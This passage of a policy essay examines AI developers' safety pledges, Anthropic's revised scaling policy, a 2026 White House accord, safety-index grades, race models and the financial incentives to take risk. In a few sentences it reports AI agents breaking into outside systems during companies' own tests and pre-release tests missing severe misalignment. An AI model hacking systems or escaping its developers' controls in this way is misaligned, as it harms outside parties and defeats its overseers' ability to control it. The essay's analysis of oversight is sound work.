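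Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the project, which tested its first bomb in July 1945. But the colleagues who stayed had little influence over what happened next. That month, 70 scientists signed a petition by Leo Szilard asking President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan without first publishing surrender terms, but it didn't reach him before Hiroshima. The head of an AI company has far more control than they did, because he can delay his own product. He could learn from Rotblat to identify the fact that would make him stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. That promise would mean more if the company described what evidence would persuade it.

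### Slowing down if others do

Many people inside the companies want to slow down, but only if others do too. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to pause. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. OpenAI also endorsed the effort, but referred to a need that may arise "at some point in the future", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

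In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, but outside evaluation doesn't slow development by itself. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He argues that researchers can learn a lot from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the extra time would also be useful to a company that slowed down alone.

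Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed the call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding back releases would not have prevented the 2026 breaches, which happened in the companies' own tests.

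Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook", though the two countries have since set up a hotline for AI incidents. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that American antitrust law could treat a slowdown agreed among the companies themselves as competitors agreeing to restrict output, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection.

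Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by racing whatever the other does, so an agreement tends to collapse unless someone enforces it. But if the company heads are sincere, each would prefer to slow down as long as the others did. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It is easier to solve because the players mainly need to know that nobody is cheating, and embedded evaluators could tell them. If a company would still race after its rivals had slowed, evaluators could expose this, but it would take a government to stop the company.

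### Stopping alone

Some critics want companies to stop without waiting for their rivals. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office to demand that it stop. Michaël Trazzi, who did the same outside Google DeepMind in London, asked only for a promise that the company would stop if its rivals did. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law against AI too powerful for people to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports. The law would bind every American company, so it avoids the objection that the careful ones would lose out to the rest.

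That objection is serious when one company stops for good. Rivals would hire its engineers, and could also take over its customers and rent its chips. BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026) quotes a June 2026 post in which Anthropic warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up". Leaving also doesn't undo the speed-up that a company has already caused. Perhaps Anthropic should never have joined the race but would still do harm by leaving now.

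The objection is much weaker against a pause that is shorter than the company's lead, because nobody overtakes it in that time. Anthropic showed that a company can slow down alone, at least a little, when it delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. For a company three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half its lead. It is too early to tell whether Anthropic's rivals will follow or use the time to catch up.

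### What a company owes while it waits

A company waiting for an agreement still has a duty to take every precaution that doesn't depend on one. For example, isolating a test from the internet protects outsiders whatever Google or a Chinese company does, and it barely reduces a developer's lead.

A company also owes its rivals a clear offer, such as a promise to delay its next model by six months if named competitors do the same and evaluators confirm it. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would tie such promises to tests for dangerous capabilities, and cites a survey in which 93 percent of 51 experts agreed that companies should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous ones. The company would not have to delay unless the others accepted, so if it says that only competition keeps it from slowing down but won't make the offer, others have reason to doubt its explanation. The offer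 would have to be hard to take back, because developers have previously withdrawn pledges to pause.

A company that blames the lack of a law should also support a law that would bind it. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period before a new model can help build its successor, and to let an agency block models that lack adequate safeguards. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that such rules would let the leading companies write the law and shut out newcomers, and that nobody would watch the regulator. Congress could reduce the first danger by letting critics help draft the rules and applying them only to the most capable models. The second is a problem with every regulator, including those that license medicines.

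A company that justifies its lead by its carefulness has to give up some of that lead to be careful. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic has moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. It also waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research on the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly measures the extra caution that Anthropic thinks is right but won't practise until its rivals have to.

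## What developers have promised

Anthropic set its 14-day wait itself and can change it. Most of developers' other safety promises are also rules they set for themselves and can change. Some are little more than hopes, while others describe when a company would stop work on a dangerous model. The companies have revised many of these promises, usually to make them less demanding.

### Aspirations, commitments and obligations

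A landlord who says he hopes to keep his tenants warm has stated an aspiration. If he says he will replace the boiler whenever the flat falls below 16 degrees, he has made a conditional commitment, and his tenants can tell whether he kept it. If the lease lets them sue him when he doesn't, he has an enforceable obligation.

Developers' own promises are nearly all of the first two kinds. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for its safety work, is an aspiration. In a post about its revised safety policy, Anthropic (2026) called the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Conditional commitments appear mostly in safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Some governments now require developers to publish a framework, but developers still write most of its contents.

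People who rely on a company's published promise have a complaint if the company later withdraws it, though a weaker one if it had warned them that it might. Engineers take jobs because of such promises, and officials may put off writing laws. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that someone "bound to himself only is not bound", because whoever can bind can also release. That is a little too harsh for a published promise, since other people rely on it.

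### Five questions for each promise

To judge how far to rely on a promise, outsiders need to know what triggers it, what the company must then do, who decides whether it has been triggered, who checks, and who can withdraw it. The table lists these details for eleven promises, some of which the companies have since replaced. In the Anthropic rows, "the trust" is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board.

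| Promise | Trigger | Action | Who decides | Who checks | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | A careful rival comes close to advanced AI first | Stop competing and help the rival | OpenAI | No one in particular | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025 version) | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability | Add safeguards before release or, if "Critical", during development | Company leaders, who can override their safety advisers | A board committee and some outside testers | OpenAI |
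| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) | A model nears a danger level before safeguards are ready | Pause training and release | Anthropic | Anthropic, with outside advice from 2024 | The board, after consulting the trust |
| The same policy, version 3.0 (2026) | A very capable model, and either a clear lead or uniformly careful rivals | Delay until the safety case is strong or matches the rivals' | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | Staff, a yearly review of procedure, and sometimes outside reviewers | The board, after consulting the trust |
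| Google's AI Principles (2018) | A proposal to build a weapon | Refuse | Google | No one in particular | Google, which did so in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | Add safeguards | Google, though it is unclear who could halt a release | Mostly Google | Google |
| Meta's framework (2025) | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Stop development | Meta's leaders | No audit system | Meta |
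| xAI's framework (2025) | Test results outside fixed limits | Unclear | xAI | Mostly xAI | xAI |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Risk above thresholds that each company sets | Don't develop or release the model | Each company | Each company, through public reports | Each company |
| White House accord (2026) | None, since it always applies | Monitor models and fix problems | Each company | An internal team, a hired auditor and a board committee | Each company |
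| Dario Amodei's pledge (November 2026) | Lack of confidence that a system is safe | Take longer | Anthropic | No one in particular | Anthropic |

In every row, the company makes the decision and can withdraw the promise, so none of the eleven promises is an enforceable obligation on its own terms. They differ far more in how clear the trigger is and whether anyone outside the company would notice a breach.

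### Promises that depend on rivals

The Charter's promise is the boldest in the table because keeping it could have meant OpenAI losing its business. OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI later cited this clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one of the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

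OpenAI would judge whether the rival was ahead, whether it was careful enough and how likely it was to succeed. Someone who agreed with Amodei in January 2026 that powerful AI might be one to two years away, and who considered Anthropic both careful and ahead, could have argued that the clause was about to apply, but OpenAI could have rejected any of these judgements without breaking its promise.

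In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that omit the Charter's clause about assisting a rival project (Euronews, 2026). Earlier that month, Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" about it, and that the solution is to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. If he is right, helping a single project to win would be a mistake. But this argument applied equally in 2018, when OpenAI had fewer rivals. The Charter was still on the company's website in June, so an outsider can't easily tell whether OpenAI has withdrawn the promise or only stopped mentioning it.

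Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has let the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Meta's commitment in its 2025 framework also depends on rivals' models. Meta said it would stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe that the company couldn't otherwise prevent, but a model wouldn't be unique in this sense if a rival's model already enabled the same catastrophe.

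These clauses are reasonable for some kinds of misuse. If one company's model already gives anyone instructions for making a virus, another company protects few people by refusing to provide them. Misalignment is different, because one developer's failure to control its models doesn't make another developer's models any safer. If two companies each have an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is almost 10 percent. A rival's carelessness may therefore justify relaxing a filter on chemistry questions, but it doesn't justify relaxing the controls on a company's own agents.

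### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation.

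The pledge had some effect. Anthropic says it pushed the company to build classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. The company activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025, at what it calls a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy.

Anthropic has loosened some details of its policy. In October 2024 it disclosed several lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page, including finishing a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It extended the deadline to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the same month it activated the third level, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer had to protect a model against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that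 the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through tricks that bypass the safeguards than through theft. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic can't expect outsiders to trust that a standard is firm when it changed the standard in the month it had to meet it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about those recommendations. Anthropic commits to delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In the first,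 Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, and it must delay until it matches them.

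Anthropic has promised to delay when it is comfortably ahead or when everyone is being careful, which is when delay would set it back least. Neither situation is likely to arise soon. The leading American companies are so close together that clear evidence of a lasting lead would be hard to find. The second situation becomes less likely with every additional competitor. If each of five rivals had an independent 70 percent chance of making a strong safety argument, the chance that all five could make one would be about 17 percent. When several companies are close together and at least one is reckless, Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to wait.

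The company gives several reasons for the change. One is a version of the replaceability argument, that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. The company had also expected governments to act as the dangers became clearer, but American policy moved towards competitiveness instead. One company may also be unable to implement some of the safeguards that the old policy envisaged for later models. The research organisation RAND, for example, judged that the highest standard of security for a model's weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

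Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models gained enough knowledge of biology to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, though passing didn't establish that it was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. A promise to act when a model crosses a threshold doesn't work well if nobody can tell whether the model has crossed it.

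Critics view the change less favorably. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". One reviewer, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic would not go that far, but version 3.0 permits something close to it. The company may go ahead with a model that poses significant risks in absolute terms if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. To do so, it must publish a report comparing itself with its competitors and get explicit approval from its board and the trust.

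Holden Karnofsky, who defined transformative AI in 2016 and now works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. But he conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus had his crew do to him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Anthropic may have good reasons to keep the power to revise its policy, but while it has that power, the policy doesn't bind it in the way the ropes bound Odysseus.

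Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while reckless rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen". Changing a promise in advance is more honest than breaking it when the time comes. But the old pledge would have mattered most if that situation had arisen, because a company doesn't need a promise to do what already suits it. The history of the policy is decent evidence that Anthropic keeps commitments that don't put it at a serious disadvantage, but it can't show whether the company would have kept one that did.

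Later revisions restored a little of what version 3.0 removed. Version 3.2, in April, let the trust request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and veto the choice of reviewers. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, though this is an aspiration rather than a promise. But the July version also narrowed access to the risk reports. In February Anthropic had promised the full text of each report to all regular staff. The July version gives it to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted copy.

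### Clear promises and measurable ones

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees had protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles explicitly ruled out building weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed both pledges in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development. They called on companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security.

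Someone could accept the national security argument and still conclude that Google's principles had meant little as promises. Rivalry between countries was not a new danger in 2025, and a promise not to build weapons means little if a company keeps it only while no important customer wants them. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Because Google's promise was clearer than the Charter, people could at least tell when Google had withdrawn it.

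Google DeepMind relies on its Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in May 2024, to address catastrophic risks. The framework lists capabilities that call for extra safeguards, such as helping with serious cyberattacks, and later versions also cover manipulation and misalignment. Google DeepMind added in 2025 that its adoption of these safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers couldn't tell which body inside the company can halt a release without executives' agreement. If none can, the executives responsible for the company's revenue also decide whether to halt a release.

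The reviewers wanted most developers to replace descriptions with measurable thresholds, but a measurable threshold can still be undemanding. In its August 2025 framework, xAI set the limit that a model should lie less than half the time on a test of whether it lies under pressure. The reviewers also found that xAI had no procedure connecting a failed threshold to a decision about release.

### Promises made together

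A joint promise should be easier for a company to keep than one it makes alone, because it knows its rivals have accepted the same restrictions. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each company would set the thresholds above which it considered risks intolerable. As a last resort, it would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below those thresholds.

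Mistral of France and Zhipu AI of China, now called Z.ai, both signed the Seoul agreement. When the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, Z.ai still had no published framework, and the institute advised Mistral to publish a full one. Neither company faced any penalty under the agreement. The agreement also makes no exception for companies with careless rivals, so it is hard to reconcile with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic could reply that each company sets its own thresholds and may consider the rest of the industry when doing so. But a threshold that rises whenever competitors behave badly would not serve its purpose, even though it would satisfy the agreement's wording.

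The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 followed that year's break-ins by AI agents. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. The accord commits the companies to ensuring that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

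The accord is stronger than the Seoul commitments on who checks the models, but weaker on what companies must do about the results. Companies agreed to fix any problems they find, but the accord has no equivalent of the Seoul promise not to build a model they can't make safe. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. A company could therefore hire a lenient firm to run easy tests. Anthropic's policy is stricter about reviewers, since it bars any who have a financial interest in the company. But it requires outside review only when the trust asks for it or when Anthropic has redacted a report on a highly capable model so heavily that outsiders can't judge the risk.

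The law firm Crowell & Moring compares the accord with the voluntary commitments President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023. Its *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord leaves open whether its steps should become law "over time". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, although plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits accusing them of coordinating to slow AI down.

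The signatories later accepted some deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced that they would hire an auditor by the end of 2026 and adopt minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They would also "aim to" have their board committees meet by the January date. These deadlines make the accord easier to check than most of the promises in the table, because by February 2027 anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is.

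### Amodei's promise to investors

At the stock market debut, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to have confidence in his systems. He also promised, in the message that the Hindustan Times quoted, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

The pledge applies when confidence is lacking, but Amodei didn't say what evidence would be enough. What it requires is clearer, since taking longer can only mean delaying a model. Under Anthropic's policy, Amodei and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on most models, so he would also judge whether he was keeping his own promise. He named nobody to check. The outside evaluators Anthropic has agreed to admit might notice if the company rushed, but they can't make it wait. Amodei or a successor could also withdraw the pledge in another speech.

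The pledge also goes beyond the company's written policy, which lets Anthropic end a delay once it no longer has a significant lead. Losing a lead to a competitor is surely a kind of business pressure, so Amodei promised shareholders something that the policy allows but does not require. A few weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the company's share filing that it would not pace frontier development on its own. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this among its main findings and adds that the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic's decision to put off training its next model by at least six weeks counts against his reading, although the delay is short. If the board removed the policy's exception for a lost lead, the pledge would become a commitment that others could check.

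### How outsiders grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI, has published its index since 2024. For the July 2026 edition it collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a questionnaire, and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, giving the indicators whatever weight they thought right, and the institute averaged their grades. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. These are some of the Future of Life Institute's results:

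| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | F |
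| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F |

The last column covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's, and the best grade in it is a D+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable. The reviewers complained about broken pledges, but Anthropic got a C+ both before and after it dropped its pledge to pause, perhaps because it improved in other ways.

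Small differences between companies' scores mean little. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the seven experts disagreed. If one of them had marked OpenAI two full grades lower throughout, its score would have fallen by about 0.29, more than its lead over Google DeepMind. The institute also chose the panel, and a developer could fairly object that several members were already known for their warnings about AI. A different panel might have been more generous, but it would probably still have ranked a company with detailed public policies above one with none.

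The index's bigger weakness is that it mostly grades what companies write and disclose. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use. OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment for its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers, but about five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's own tests. The institute also advises each company on how to raise its score "with relatively modest effort", and much of that advice is to publish something. Mistral could probably move up from last place by publishing a framework and a whistleblowing policy, without changing its models.

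## How commercial incentives bear on safety

Even a company with excellent written policies has a financial incentive to take too much risk, because other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. Competition strengthens that incentive. Safety can be profitable, but mainly when it prevents failures that customers notice.

### Who pays for a catastrophe

Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, runs a 1 percent risk of causing $100 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is $1 trillion. The company can lose only its own value, so its expected loss is $15 billion. If a delay would remove the risk but cost the company $50 billion, the delay is worth it to society. But delaying would leave the company $35 billion worse off on average, so it won't delay if it cares only about profit.

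The harm that the company couldn't pay for is an externality. The legal economist Steven Shavell described this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem". People who can't pay for all the damage they might do have too little reason to prevent it. In the example, the delay is profitable for the company only if the risk is above 3.3 percent, but society gains from it at any risk above 0.05 percent.

The threat of lawsuits can't close this gap. At a 1 percent risk, the delay would be profitable only if a catastrophe cost the company $5 trillion, more than three times what it has. The usual remedy is compulsory insurance, because an insurer charges for a risk before anything goes wrong. But Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

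The owners would suffer in the catastrophe too, but that may not be enough to make them prefer the delay. Anthropic's seven founders held shares worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), or an average of about $21 billion each. The delay in the example would cost each of them about $700 million, while a 1 percent chance of losing all their shares is an expected loss of about $200 million. For self-interest to favor the delay, a founder would have to value everything else they would lose in the catastrophe at about $50 billion or more. Whenever people drive, they accept small risks to their family's lives for much less, even though many would say those lives are worth more than any sum.

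The example also leaves out what customers lose during a delay. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured only about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations. If the company's $50 billion were 2.2 percent of the total, the delay would cost society about $2.3 trillion, which is more than the expected harm. This is a serious objection to assuming that delay always costs society little. But much of what a delayed company loses goes to rivals that sell similar products, and most of the other benefits would only be postponed. Little of either the benefits or the harm would appear in the company's accounts, so its profits are a poor guide to which is larger.

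A higher risk would change the company's decision. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. At 10 percent, the company's expected loss would be $150 billion, and the delay would be profitable. However, Amodei's estimate covers AI as a whole, and one company's delay does not reduce the danger from its rivals' systems.

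### A race between developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled what rivalry does to precautions. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability c between 0 and μ (mu), and the team chooses a safety level s between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for complete safety. Its score is:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI. It succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. When μ is small, the teams differ little in capability, so cutting safety is an effective way to get ahead.

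Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing its own. Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), which equals se, so the team gains εse/μ. It also makes its own victory more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain equals the cost when:

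s = μ/(en)

If this exceeds 1, the teams take full precautions. More enmity lowers s because losing hurts more. More teams also lower s, because a team that will probably lose has little to fear from making its own victory riskier.

The precautions a team takes depend on what it knows about its rivals. A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions if it is weak. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity between teams. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

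The table gives the chance of disaster from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues when μ is 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

The most capable team wins in all three situations, as it would if every team took full precautions. Taking fewer precautions therefore endangers everyone without changing who wins.

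These patterns have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability, enmity (e) is 0.5 and μ is 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Public information can also be slightly safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low. But the risk is never higher when teams know nobody's capability than when they have private or public information.

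### How real companies differ from the model

In the model, a company that would be worthless if a rival won has an enmity (e) of 1, even if the two chief executives are friends, because it gets nothing from either a rival's success or a disaster. Benchmarks also let companies estimate each other's capabilities, and the leaders are only months apart, which the model implies is a dangerous combination.

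Other assumptions fit less well. The model has one race and one winner, but none of the paid AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A company that falls behind can keep selling and try again, so its e is probably below 1. The model is too optimistic in another respect, because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster in it, while a real company in fifth place could cause one too.

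The teams in the model also know exactly how much danger they are accepting, whereas Anthropic's tests before release missed severe misalignment in its own AI models. In the model, safety always slows the teams down. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion, objected that teams may need some safety for their AI to work in the real world at all, and suggested adding a government regulator, which the model lacks.

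The result about information could also mislead a policymaker, because it concerns what teams know about each other's capability, not each other's precautions. A company may cut corners if it learns that its rival is close behind, but it has less reason to if it learns that the rival is being careful. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

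For these reasons, the percentages are useless as forecasts. The model is more useful as evidence that sensible teams can produce an outcome none of them would have chosen, and that a merger or a friendlier rivalry could help.

### How much money is at stake

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering by selling about 980 million shares at $83 each. A private sale to companies including Microsoft and Nvidia brought the total to $107.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) calls the public offering the biggest in history. The shares ended their first day at $97.17, up 17 percent.

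Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Most of its $104 billion net loss over those nine months was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, so its operating results are more informative. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second.

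OpenAI hasn't listed its shares, so its figures are less reliable. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, takes OpenAI's 2025 results from a leaked statement. In October 2026 OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Sam Altman's best-known figure for OpenAI's spending plans, about $1.4 trillion over eight years, dates from November 2025 and may have changed since.

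| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.59 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Yearly pace of revenue in autumn 2026 | About $68 billion | About $50 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion, third quarter of 2026 | $20.92 billion, all of 2025 |
| Valuation | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price | $1.25 trillion sought |
| Planned spending, mostly on computing | $895.4 billion committed | About $1.4 trillion, as of 2025 |

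Investors valued Anthropic at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, which makes sense only if they expect revenue to keep growing fast. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth had already slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. She adds that lower prices reduced third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million.

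A company valued this highly has a lot to lose from a delay. If investors discount future profits by 10 percent a year, delaying all of a $1.5 trillion company's profits by four months would lower its value by about $47 billion. The $50 billion delay in the first example is therefore fairly short, at just over four months. The real loss could be smaller, because existing models would keep earning money, or larger, because customers might leave for good.

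### Why fixed commitments make delay costly

Anthropic has $895.4 billion in commitments, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Payments to SpaceX's AI unit alone will be about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic must pay for much of this capacity whether it uses it or not, while many of its customers can stop spending at any time.

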